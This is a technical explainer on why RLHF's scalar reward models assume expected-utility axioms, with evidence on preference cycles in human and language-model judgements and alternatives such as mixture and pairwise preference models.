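# Trainable models of preferences that break the expected-utility axioms, and why scalar reward is still used

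## Expected utility, scalar reward and the assumptions that join them

Preference learning trains a machine-learning system on judgements about which of its outputs is better. It provides much of the training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. A human annotator, or a second language model, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these picks to fit a reward model, which gives every response a single number, its scalar reward. They then adjust the language model until its responses score well on average. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

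Scoring each response with a single number assumes that the judgements form a ranking, and averaging those numbers assumes much more. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which conditions preferences must meet before averages can represent them. Real preference data do not always meet these conditions, and researchers have since built trainable models that drop one or another. Some allow preferences that form cycles or change with the options available. Others allow risks to be weighed unevenly, some options to be left unranked, or one consideration to take strict priority over the rest. Scalar reward is still the usual choice.

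### The four axioms

The von Neumann-Morgenstern (vNM) theorem concerns choices between gambles as well as certain outcomes. For example, a person may have to choose between a banana and a coin flip for an apple. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) restates the theorem's four axioms for machine learning, and its examples about fruit and chocolate can illustrate all four.

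*Completeness* means that for any two gambles, a person either prefers one or finds them equally good. A person can be indifferent between an apple and a banana without violating the axiom. They violate it if they can't compare two options at all, as happens to many people when they try to weigh justice against mercy.

*Transitivity* means that anyone who prefers the apple to the banana and the banana to the chocolate also prefers the apple to the chocolate.

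*Continuity* means that if a person ranks one option between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as good to them as the middle option. For example, someone who prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate must be indifferent between a sure banana and a coin flip that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails, for some weighting of the coin. If the chocolate is replaced with a fatal poison, a person who would accept no chance of poison, however small, violates the axiom.

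*Independence* means that whatever two gambles have in common doesn't affect which one a person prefers. Suppose two coins have the same chance of landing heads. One pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails, and the other pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. A person who prefers apples to bananas must pick the first coin, however unlikely heads is. Independence is the least obvious of the four axioms, and Bowling and colleagues note that it drew scepticism from the start.

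The theorem is that preferences over gambles satisfy all four axioms if and only if some function $u$ represents them. The person weakly prefers one gamble to another exactly when its $u$ is at least as high, and the $u$ of a gamble is the probability-weighted average over its outcomes:

$$u(p_1h_1+\dots+p_nh_n)=p_1u(h_1)+\dots+p_nu(h_n)$$

Continuity provides a way to measure $u$. Set $u$ to 1 for the apple and 0 for the chocolate. If the person is indifferent between the banana and a gamble with a 40% chance of the apple and a 60% chance of the chocolate, the banana has a utility of 0.4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, but the preferences determine everything else. The "only if" half matters just as much for machine learning, because if someone breaks even one axiom, no such function exists, and maximising an average cannot faithfully represent what they want, whatever numbers are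 chosen.

Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom when reward arrives step by step, as it does for a robot moving around a room. A language model in RLHF usually gets one score for a complete response, so the four expected-utility axioms are enough here.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) established the method with simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and could pick a clip, call the two equally good, or say that they could not compare them. OpenAI's InstructGPT project later applied the method to a general-purpose language model, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the steps.

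The project began with a language model that the team had already trained to imitate contractors' demonstrations. Contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and the team split each ranking into all its pairs, which gave six pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the next step needed a statistical model of choice.

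That model is nearly always Bradley-Terry. Zermelo devised it for chess in 1928, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect more than twenty ways of arriving at it, from axioms about choice to sudden-death play-offs. Each response $y$ has a fixed score $r(y)$, and the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference of their scores:

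$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2)=\frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)}+e^{r(y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The first response's score minus the second's is the natural logarithm of the odds that the first response wins. Equal scores give it a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%.

To get a reward model, the InstructGPT team took its starting model, removed the last layer and trained the network to output one number for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. For each pair with a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$, training lowers the loss

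$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

which is small when the winner scores well above the loser and large when the order is wrong. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the loss unchanged, so only differences carry information.

The last step trains the policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Its objective is the mean reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

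$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The InstructGPT team added the penalty to keep the policy from over-optimising an imperfect reward model. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) adds a related reason: the penalty keeps the policy's responses close to the kind in the reward model's training data, where its scores are more trustworthy. The problem has an exact solution, which Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give as

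$$\pi^*(y\,|\,x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\,|\,x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

As $\beta$ shrinks, the probability piles up on the single response with the highest reward.

### Where each assumption comes in

*The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, describes the vNM theorem as giving designers a licence to build reward functions. The theorem applies only if preferences satisfy its axioms, which RLHF assumes at different points, mostly without testing them.

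The completeness assumption enters when the data are prepared, before any model is trained. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a win for each side, which is harmless, but they dropped every pair that a contractor could not compare, so the training data contain ties but no record of incomparable pairs. The reward model still scores both members of such a pair, and so ranks them.

A scalar reward can represent only transitive preferences, because real numbers are ordered. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) notes that relying on scalar rewards imposes a total ordering on preferences. The data format can impose an order even before the reward model is trained, because a labeler who has to rank nine responses cannot record a cycle among them. Dropping Bradley-Terry while keeping the scalar does not remove the constraint. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward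 Modeling* (2024) proposes reward models that act as classifiers and aim only to get the order right, but these models still rank responses transitively.

Bradley-Terry covers choices between two options. It is usually extended to larger menus with a rule from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, under which the chance of choosing an option is its $e^{r}$ divided by the sum of $e^{r}$ over everything on the menu. This rule also assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). If people choose A three times as often as B when those are the only options, they must still do so after C is added. IIA is different from the vNM independence axiom, which is about gambles. Christiano and colleagues presented their model as the pairwise case of Luce's rule. InstructGPT's data depend on an assumption similar to IIA, because splitting a ranking of nine responses into 36 pairs assumes that the labeler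 would have ordered each pair the same way without seeing the other seven.

A policy is a gamble over responses. Training ranks these gambles by their mean reward, which assumes the independence and continuity axioms. Annotators see only finished responses and are not asked to choose between, for example, a dependable answer for certain and a 30% chance of a brilliant one. Their comparisons therefore cannot confirm or refute either axiom, however many are collected.

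This matters because a gap in vNM utility reflects the risks a person would accept, whereas a gap in Bradley-Terry reward reflects how reliably annotators pick one response over the other, and nothing guarantees that the two agree. For example, if the dependable response has a reward of 0, a brilliant one 10 and a poor one −3, a policy that produces the brilliant response 30% of the time and the poor one otherwise has a mean reward of 0.9. It therefore outranks a policy that always gives the dependable response, even though the dependable response would win about two in three head-to-head comparisons. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that even where Bradley-Terry describes the preferences perfectly, the policy that maximises reward can differ from the one that maximises the chance of winning.

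(Strictly, the penalised objective is not an expected utility. The KL penalty is an average over responses, but what it averages is the logarithm of $\pi(y\,|\,x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\,|\,x)$, which changes with the policy, whereas a utility attaches a fixed number to each response. But it is there to restrain training, and nobody offers it as a description of what annotators want.)

In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert goes further and argues that essentially none of the vNM conditions is met. He says preferences drift while people label, depend on framing, can become intransitive when the question is complex, and have many dimensions. He is summarizing for a course, not reporting measurements. He also combines two objections, that preferences violate the axioms and that there may be no fixed set of preferences to learn. Drift over time breaks no axiom, because the theorem starts from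 one fixed set of preferences, so it supports only the second objection.

### Three responses that no scalar fits

Suppose annotators compare three responses to one prompt. A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time. A scalar reward that matched even the direction of these results would need $r_A>r_B$, $r_B>r_C$ and $r_C>r_A$. No three numbers satisfy all three inequalities, whether or not the model uses the logistic function to turn rewards into probabilities.

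Bradley-Terry also imposes the stricter condition that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B at odds of 9 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 2, A should beat C at 13.5 to 1, or 93% of the time, but in the data A beats C 30% of the time.

The fitting procedure returns an answer regardless. At the best fit, as Hamilton and colleagues show, the predicted number of wins for each response equals the observed number. So if annotators compare every pair equally often, the ranking follows the average win rates: 0.60 for A, 0.55 for C and 0.35 for B. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) cites a matching result from a concurrent paper, that an unrestricted Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by the Borda count, the voting rule that scores each candidate by how many rivals it beats across all the ballots. With B's reward set to 0, C gets 0.55 and A gets 0.69. The fitted win rates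 look like this:

| Comparison | Observed | Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| B beats C | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| C beats A | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Two of the three results are now reversed. A ranks first although C beats it 70% of the time, and policy training turns a small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour. If the starting model gives the three responses equal probability and $\beta$ is 0.1, the formula for the best policy gives A a probability of about 80% and C about 20%. An equilibrium policy, a distribution over responses that no other distribution beats more than half the time, would give C the highest probability and A the lowest.

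Putting A first is defensible, since A has the best overall record against the other responses. But that record depends on which responses are compared and how often. If the three win rates stay the same but annotators compare A with C more than 1.25 times as often as each of the other pairs, C ranks first. Munos and colleagues count this among the general drawbacks of reward models, because the scores depend on which responses were in the training comparisons, whereas a model that takes both responses as input has no such dependence in principle.

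A cycle in the data need not mean that anybody is confused. Take three voters with perfectly transitive rankings:

- the first ranks A over B over C
- the second ranks B over C over A
- the third ranks C over A over B

Suppose one voter ranks three options in the order A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Majorities of two to one then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a pattern voting theorists call a Condorcet cycle. Reward models are trained on pooled judgements, so their data can contain such a cycle even when every annotator is consistent. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes gives all three options equal scores, as it would for a population with no preferences among them.

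Pooling cannot explain every cycle, though. A transitive ranking can satisfy at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so in any mixture of transitive annotators the three win rates add up to at most 2. The three voters' rates add up to exactly 2, but the rates of 90%, 60% and 70% add up to 2.2, so some of the individual annotators' judgements must be cyclic too. How often either kind of cycle occurs in real data has to be measured.

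Theorists worked out decades ago what remains true of the vNM theorem when an axiom is dropped. Bowling and colleagues cite Robert Aumann, who dropped completeness in 1962, and Melvin Hausner, whose 1953 version without continuity has multidimensional utilities. They also show that a hard constraint, such as maximising one reward while keeping the average of another above a limit, can break both independence and continuity. The trainable models can be grouped similarly, by the axioms they break.

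| Assumption dropped | What the model can then represent | Family of models |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | A beats B, B beats C and C beats A | Pairwise preference models, often with an equilibrium policy as the target of training |
| IIA | The odds between A and B shift when C joins the menu | Menu-dependent choice models |
| Independence | A gamble is worth more or less than the average of its outcomes | Models that weigh risk non-linearly |
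| Completeness | Two responses are neither ranked nor equally good | Models with unranked options |
| Continuity | No gain on one consideration makes up for any loss on another | Models with strict priorities |

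## How often preference data break the axioms, and whether mixed populations explain it

Ordinary comparison data can contradict only one of the four vNM axioms, transitivity. Violations appear as preference cycles, which are easy to count when a dataset includes all three comparisons among three responses. The counts are harder to interpret, because a judge with transitive preferences can also produce cycles by making mistakes.

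### How transitive preferences produce cyclic data

Suppose a judge ranks A over B over C and reports each comparison correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others. A cycle arises if the judge makes a single mistake, on A against C, or gets that comparison right and the other two wrong. The total probability is

$$p^2(1-p)+p(1-p)^2=p(1-p)$$

A judge who is right 90% of the time produces cycles in 9% of triples. The rate rises to 19% for a judge who is right 75% of the time, and to 25% for one who chooses at random.

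Position bias can also produce cycles. A judge that always picks the response shown first will give cyclic answers if it sees A before B, B before C, and C before A, even though its choices don't depend on the content. If the order of each pair is randomized independently, a quarter of its triples will be cyclic on average.

Ties also cause problems, because when three responses are equally good and the judge has to pick, its choices may be close to random. Letting the judge declare a tie helps less than one might expect. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) built pairs of responses that followed every formatting instruction and differed only in style, then asked four open-weight models which followed the format better. The models declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, but when they scored each response separately, they gave both the same score in 85% to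 93%.

A sound test therefore presents each pair of options repeatedly and in both orders. For a language model set to give its most probable answer, repeating an identical prompt adds little, so the order or wording has to change. The test then compares the choice frequencies with a stochastic model of transitivity, which specifies the frequencies that a transitive but variable chooser could produce. Researchers use three such models, in which $P_{AB}$ is the probability of choosing A over B.

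| Model | Condition | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | If $P_{AB}$ and $P_{BC}$ are at least ½, so is $P_{AC}$ | One ranking, with the higher option chosen at least half the time |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | If $P_{AB}$ and $P_{BC}$ are at least ½, $P_{AC}$ is at least as large as the larger of them | One ranking, with independent noise on each option's score, as in Bradley-Terry |
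| Mixture of rankings | $P_{AB}+P_{BC}-P_{AC}\le 1$ | A transitive ranking drawn afresh for each choice |

The mixture condition restates the earlier limit on mixed populations, that the three win rates around a loop add up to at most 2. With up to five options, a mixed population can produce any win rates that meet this condition. Larger sets must also satisfy further inequalities.

These conditions are strict. With five options, only 12% of all possible sets of choice probabilities satisfy weak stochastic transitivity and 5% satisfy the mixture model, according to *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025). But a chooser that chooses 50-50 between every pair of options passes all three tests, so a chooser can pass because it has no preferences.

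### What people do

The classic experiment on individuals is Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). One set of gambles started with a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 and ended with an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00, and each step raised the chance by 1/24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents. Tversky showed each chance as a sector of a wheel, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to pay. Participants tended to choose the larger prize when they compared neighbours and the better odds when they compared the two ends of the series, which makes a cycle. Tversky had selected the eight participants from a group of 18 because a preliminary session suggested they would choose this way, so his results can't be used to estimate how common cycles are.

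In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober questioned whether Tversky's data, and data from more than 20 other studies reporting intransitive choices by people or animals, showed intransitive preferences. Tversky had tested weak stochastic transitivity, but a person can fail that test without holding a cyclic preference. Someone who wavers between the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B can fail it over many trials, just as three voters with those rankings produce a Condorcet cycle. When Regenwetter and colleagues instead tested the data against a mixture model of transitive rankings, many of the studies were consistent with transitive preferences. Psychologists still disagree about the remaining cases.

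It is risky to cite Tversky as proof that annotators have cyclic preferences, because his gambles were designed to produce cycles and the evidence for those cycles weakened under a better statistical model. The weaker evidence does not show that annotators' preferences are transitive either, since two long answers can differ in many more ways than two gambles can.

Annotation data seldom show whether pooled annotators' preferences form cycles, because the format often hides cycles or rules them out. Many datasets contain only two responses per prompt, and a cycle needs at least three. Others infer preferences from scores. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) assembled 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers, largely from a collection based on Reddit and Stack Exchange votes. That collection counts one comment as preferred to another if it was posted later and still has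 the higher score. Because the preferred comment always has the higher score, no cycle can occur, whatever the voters thought. The evidence about pooled annotators is therefore mostly indirect, and comes from fitting mixtures of rankings to their choices.

### What language models do

LLM judges are easier to test because a researcher can ask for any comparison and repeat it. Two studies report how often the judges' verdicts break transitivity.

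| Judge | Material | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Long answers to questions (Jahan and colleagues) | 4.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout | Same | 12.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Same | 15.3% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset (Tripathi and colleagues) | 7.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Same | 10.8% |

The two studies count violations differently. Jahan and colleagues call a triple untestable if the same answer wins the first two comparisons, because no third result could then complete a cycle. If their percentages exclude such triples, a judge choosing at random would score 33% rather than 25%, and the share of all triples that are cyclic would be about two-thirds of the figures in the table. Tripathi and colleagues record a violation whenever A beats B, B beats C and A fails to beat C, which would also include a tie between A and C.

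Position bias may account for part of the first three figures. When Jahan and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers in a separate test, accuracy against the human choices fell by 2.0 percentage points for Gemini and 1.7 for Llama-4, and rose by 0.5 for GPT-4o. The models most affected by the swap also had the most cycles, but three models are too few to establish a relationship. The net change in accuracy probably understates position bias, because verdicts that flip in opposite directions cancel out. Tripathi and colleagues varied the order in their test and still found violations.

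A judge with a transitive ranking could produce any of these rates by reporting that ranking unreliably. By the formula above, a judge that reports its ranking correctly 95% of the time has a cycle rate of 4.75%, and one that is correct 81% of the time has a rate of about 15%. The rates alone therefore cannot show whether the judges have underlying transitive rankings.

Song and colleagues ran a fuller test with Tversky's gambles and two similar sets. They gave them to ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, using ten random seeds, both orders of presentation and six ways of writing the probabilities and prizes, for a total of 60,000 choices. They compared each transitive choice model with one that had no transitivity constraint. Out of 600 comparisons, 11 gave substantial evidence against transitivity, ten of them against the mixture model. All 11 came from Llama versions tuned for chat or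 instructions, and seven came from the 8-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Llama 3. The result is weaker support for transitivity than it appears, because Song and colleagues combined the choices from both orders. A Llama version that always picked the gamble shown first would have split every pair evenly and passed.

More capable models seem to produce fewer cycles. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then begin the chosen one. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the tasks were answering Quora-style questions, models that scored higher on a general capability index were less likely to produce a cycle (correlation −0.67).

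Position bias weakens this finding. Wang and colleagues randomised which task came first but computed cycles from the raw choices. After they dropped the models with the strongest position bias, the correlation for the questions was −0.60, and a rank-based version was no longer statistically significant. For a second set of tasks, taken from professional occupations, the correlation shrank to −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with 13 models. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered figures because they consider a model with cyclic choices incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for predicting behaviour, but the cause matters when deciding whether a scalar reward can represent what a judge values, because asking in both orders removes much of the position bias without removing genuine cycles. The models were also choosing work for themselves, not judging answers, so the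 trend may not apply to LLM judges.

The most demanding test is of moral judgements. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave five models pairs of short scenes and asked which was morally worse. Each scene violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for others' physical safety. Each model compared all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models. The team read the probability of each option from the model's first output token rather than sampling answers repeatedly.

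Weak stochastic transitivity held in 36 of the 60 sets. Only 8 sets fitted a single ranking that the model followed at least 90% of the time, and GPT-5.2 produced 6 of those. The mixture model held in 13 sets. These tests are strict, since a single bad triple out of 35 is enough to fail a set. Random answers would pass the weak test only 0.24% of the time, because only 5,040 of the roughly 2.1 million possible outcomes of 21 comparisons match a ranking of the seven principles. The models' choices were far from random, since 60% of the sets passed.

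Swapping the order of the two scenes changed the ranking or the violations in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all severities and both orders, four of the five models satisfied both the weak test and the mixture test. They call this an artifact of aggregation, because for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. Their case is strong for averaging over severities, which blends different scenes. But averaging over the two orders is also the usual remedy for position bias. Because the analysis does both at once, it cannot separate the effect of correcting position bias from the artifact of blending scenes.

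### Can several rankings explain the cycles?

Section 1 showed three consistent voters producing a cycle when their votes are pooled. If voters never make mistakes, a cycle needs at least three different rankings, because with only two the larger group wins every vote. If voters follow Bradley-Terry, two groups can be enough. Suppose 60% of annotators give A, C and B scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the other 40% give B, C and A scores of 4, 2 and 0. The two groups rank the options in opposite orders, and the smaller group's preferences are more decisive. Across the whole population, A beats B 54% of the time, B beats C 51% of the time, and C beats A 51% of the time.

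A mixture of Bradley-Terry models describes data of this kind. Each choice comes from one of several hidden orderings, and each ordering has its own set of scores. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, use a version that also allows for random answers:

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+(1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})\right]$$

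Here $\pi_k$ is the share of choices made under ordering $k$, and $\theta_{ik}$ is item $i$'s score in that ordering. $\alpha_k$ is the share of those choices decided by a coin flip. Chawla and colleagues included $\alpha_k$ because language models often decline to choose in hard moral cases and then pick at random.

Fitting the model means finding weights, scores and coin-flip rates that make the observed choices probable. Chawla and colleagues allow up to five orderings and start from a prior distribution that gives unneeded orderings very little weight. A sampling algorithm then draws many sets of parameters in proportion to how well they fit both the data and the prior. The team counts the orderings by taking the exponential of the entropy of the weights, which is 1 if one ordering has all the weight and 5 if five share it equally. In tests on artificial data with known orderings, the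 method recovered up to four orderings well and did worse with five.

They applied it to seven open-weight models and four tasks with 50 items each:

- deciding which of two jokes is funnier
- choosing whom a runaway car should hit, in dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment
- saying which of two US cities is larger
- saying which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life

Every pair of options appeared in both orders and in four wordings. In nearly every combination of model and task, the choices violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than sampling noise would explain. The violations persisted when the team analysed each wording and order separately, although fixing the order does not remove a consistent bias towards the first option. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, preferred to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman,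 yet strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

That example is a true cycle, but most of the test concerns a weaker violation. If A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and A beats C 75% of the time, strong stochastic transitivity fails even though the choices clearly rank A over B over C. So the result rules out Bradley-Terry, and any other single ranking with independent noise, but it doesn't show how often the choices are cyclic.

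The more direct evidence for several orderings is how well the mixture predicts new choices. Chawla and colleagues tested this with five-fold cross-validation, holding out a fifth of the item pairs each time. In most cases the mixture did at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model, with or without coin flips. It improved predictions most for the moral dilemmas and half-lives, and little or not at all for the jokes and city populations, although the fits had found more than one ordering there for most models.

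The number of orderings is less certain. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit used only one ordering, so a mixture cannot have caused violations there. The highest counts, such as 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the moral dilemmas, are in the range where the method performed poorly on artificial data. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that their model cannot distinguish several orderings from correlated noise (errors that affect related items together).

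An ordering in the mixture can also reflect a recurring factual error rather than a set of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population in two orderings that together accounted for 41% of its choices, and 41st in its most common ordering. Denver is the 19th-largest US city.

The team also fitted the mixture to human answers to the moral dilemmas, which is the closest any of these measurements comes to a pooled set of annotators. The fit produced three orderings. The first, with 59% of the weight, ranks saving children and pregnant women above saving executives and criminals. The second, with 26%, is nearly the reverse and ranks doctors and executives highly. The third, with 15%, has no clear relation to the ranking the team found in Gemma 4 31B. That model's choices resemble those of the 59% group. A scalar reward fitted to all the answers would blend these views into one ranking.

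Chawla and colleagues and Wasson and colleagues seem to disagree about whether language models draw on several rankings. Bradley-Terry noise is equivalent to drawing a ranking at random, so any mixture of Bradley-Terry models satisfies the mixture condition. The 47 sets of moral choices that failed this condition therefore cannot fit Chawla's model exactly, however many orderings it includes. The disagreement may arise partly because Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture to choices pooled across wordings and orders, whereas Wasson and colleagues tested one order at a time. When Wasson and colleagues pooled their own data, it mostly passed the mixture test. Some of the orderings in Chawla's model may therefore reflect different ways of asking the question rather than different views held by the language model.

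Wasson and colleagues also use a stricter test. They check whether a mixture can reproduce the probabilities exactly, while Chawla and colleagues check whether it predicts better than a single ranking, so both results can be true. The mixture explanation is more plausible from the start for human annotators, because they are separate people with separate opinions.

### What ordinary reward learning does with a mixed population

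A reward model trained on a mixed population still has to produce one score per response. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which ranking it produces. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model. It could be the annotator's identity, the instructions the annotator had, or a passing mood. If $u(a,z)$ is the utility of response $a$ in context $z$, the data record only an average over contexts:

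$$p(a,b)=\Pr_z\big[u(a,z)>u(b,z)\big]+\tfrac12\Pr_z\big[u(a,z)=u(b,z)\big]$$

They prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, here the average of $p(a,b)$ over all the alternatives $b$. They assume unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, a reward model that can assign any score to any response, and a small penalty on large scores, which ensures a single best fit.

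At the best fit, predicted wins again match observed wins, apart from a term that the penalty adds. With $\hat u(a)$ for the learned score and $c$ for a positive constant set by the penalty, every response $a$ satisfies

$$\sum_b p(a,b)=\sum_b\sigma\big(\hat u(a)-\hat u(b)\big)+c\,\hat u(a)$$

where both sums count a response as beating itself half the time. The right-hand side grows with $\hat u(a)$, so a response with a higher learned score must have a higher total on the left, and that total is its Borda count multiplied by the number of responses.

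The Borda count can differ from average utility because a comparison records which response someone prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer other content to information about Pell Grants, which are US federal aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users value the other content at 1 and the grant information at 0, while the remaining 20% value the other content at 1 and the grant information at 20. The grant information has the higher average utility, 4 against 1, but it loses 80% of comparisons, so the reward model ranks it lower. The theorem also implies that annotators who know how their answers are combined can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences, as voters can in an election.

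The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, distributional preference learning, gives each response a distribution of scores. One version predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and computes the chance that $a$ beats $b$ as

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2+s(b)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread suggests that the response's value depends on something the model cannot see. This version still cannot represent a cycle, because whichever response has the higher mean wins more than half the time. It makes disagreement visible but keeps the ranking.

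They tested the method on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, for which some annotators were told to pick the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. The combined data don't record which instruction applied, so the instruction is a hidden context. Many jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a chatbot's safety training, worked by setting helpfulness against harmlessness. A jailbroken answer rates well on one and badly on the other, so its estimated scores are widely spread. When the team penalised responses for this spread, the reward model ranked jailbroken answers higher much less often. The 2023 test covered only the reward model's choices, not a chatbot trained on them, and the result depends on the training data containing the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness.

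### Why pairs of responses cannot reveal the groups

Recovering the groups themselves, with the size and ranking of each, would be even more useful, but anonymous pairwise data are not enough for this in general. Suppose half the annotators rank A over B over C and the other half rank C over B over A. Every pair then splits 50-50. The same happens if half rank B over A over C and half rank C over A over B, or if everyone is indifferent and flips a coin. Collecting more single comparisons from anonymous annotators would not distinguish these populations.

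In their survey, Raheja and Pochhi state the general result that when annotators differ, pairwise preferences cannot identify the distribution of types, and rankings of at least three responses are necessary. In the example, a single round of three-way rankings would separate the two divided populations, because one would return only A-B-C and C-B-A, and the other only B-A-C and C-A-B. Several comparisons linked to the same annotator can replace a three-way ranking, since together they reveal one.

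Chawla and colleagues can estimate their orderings from pairs only because they assume that there are few orderings and that each follows Bradley-Terry. Even under these assumptions, pairwise choices from two equally large groups with exactly opposite scores would be indistinguishable from those of one group choosing at random. The rankings collected for InstructGPT contained information that pairs lack, but the reward model's loss doesn't use it because it treats each pair as a separate comparison.

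## Models that score pairs of responses instead of single ones

A pairwise preference model takes two responses at once and returns the probability that the first is preferred. Unlike a scalar reward, it doesn't have to rank the responses, so it can learn preference cycles.

### Classifiers that read both responses

The most direct design puts both responses into the input of one language model. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* describes two versions. PairRM, from 2023, joins the prompt and the two responses into a single sequence and predicts the winner from the last token. Munos and colleagues wrote the comparison as an instruction, asking which of two summaries was better, 1 or 2. They used the network's raw output for one chosen token as the preference score, which is the log-odds that the first response wins. Training raises the probability of the annotator's choice, much as it does for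 a reward model, but computes that probability from one joint score instead of the difference between two separate scores.

The order of the responses affects the model's output because each token can draw on the tokens before it but not on those after it. The network can therefore use the first response when processing the second, but not the reverse. Shuffling the order during training helps, but *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* still describes the output as highly asymmetric.

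The order of a pair can greatly affect which response a model picks. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) tests language models on pairs of formal mathematical proofs. Claude Opus 4.5 picked the correct proof 85.0% of the time when it came first and 69.7% when it came second. For DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a specialised theorem prover, the figures were 94.9% and 9.8%, so it mostly chose whichever proof came first.

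Models trained specifically to compare responses are also sensitive to the order of the responses. RRM-7B, a reward model that reads both responses, scored 75.8% on an instruction-following test with one ordering of the pairs and 29.6% with another, according to *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). *AesRM* (2026) reports that UniRM, which can compare videos, reversed its preference on 29.9% of pairs in one benchmark and 10.4% in another when the order changed.

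Developers have tried several ways to stop the order of the responses from affecting the model's verdict. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) puts both orders of each pair in the same training batch and adds a penalty when the two verdicts are inconsistent. *Writing-Zero* (2025) describes a pairwise model that initially favoured the second response. During reinforcement learning, the rate at which it preferred the first moved towards 50%. Individual verdicts could still depend on order, however, if the effects cancel out across pairs.

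*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) scores each pair in both orders and subtracts one score from the other. Swapping the responses then only flips the sign of the result, so their order can't affect the verdict. The paper also reports that showing the model both responses gives better agreement with human choices than scoring each one alone. But in *FormalRewardBench*, DeepSeek-Prover did better when it scored proofs one at a time (13.7%) than when it had to pick the correct proof in both orders (9.4%).

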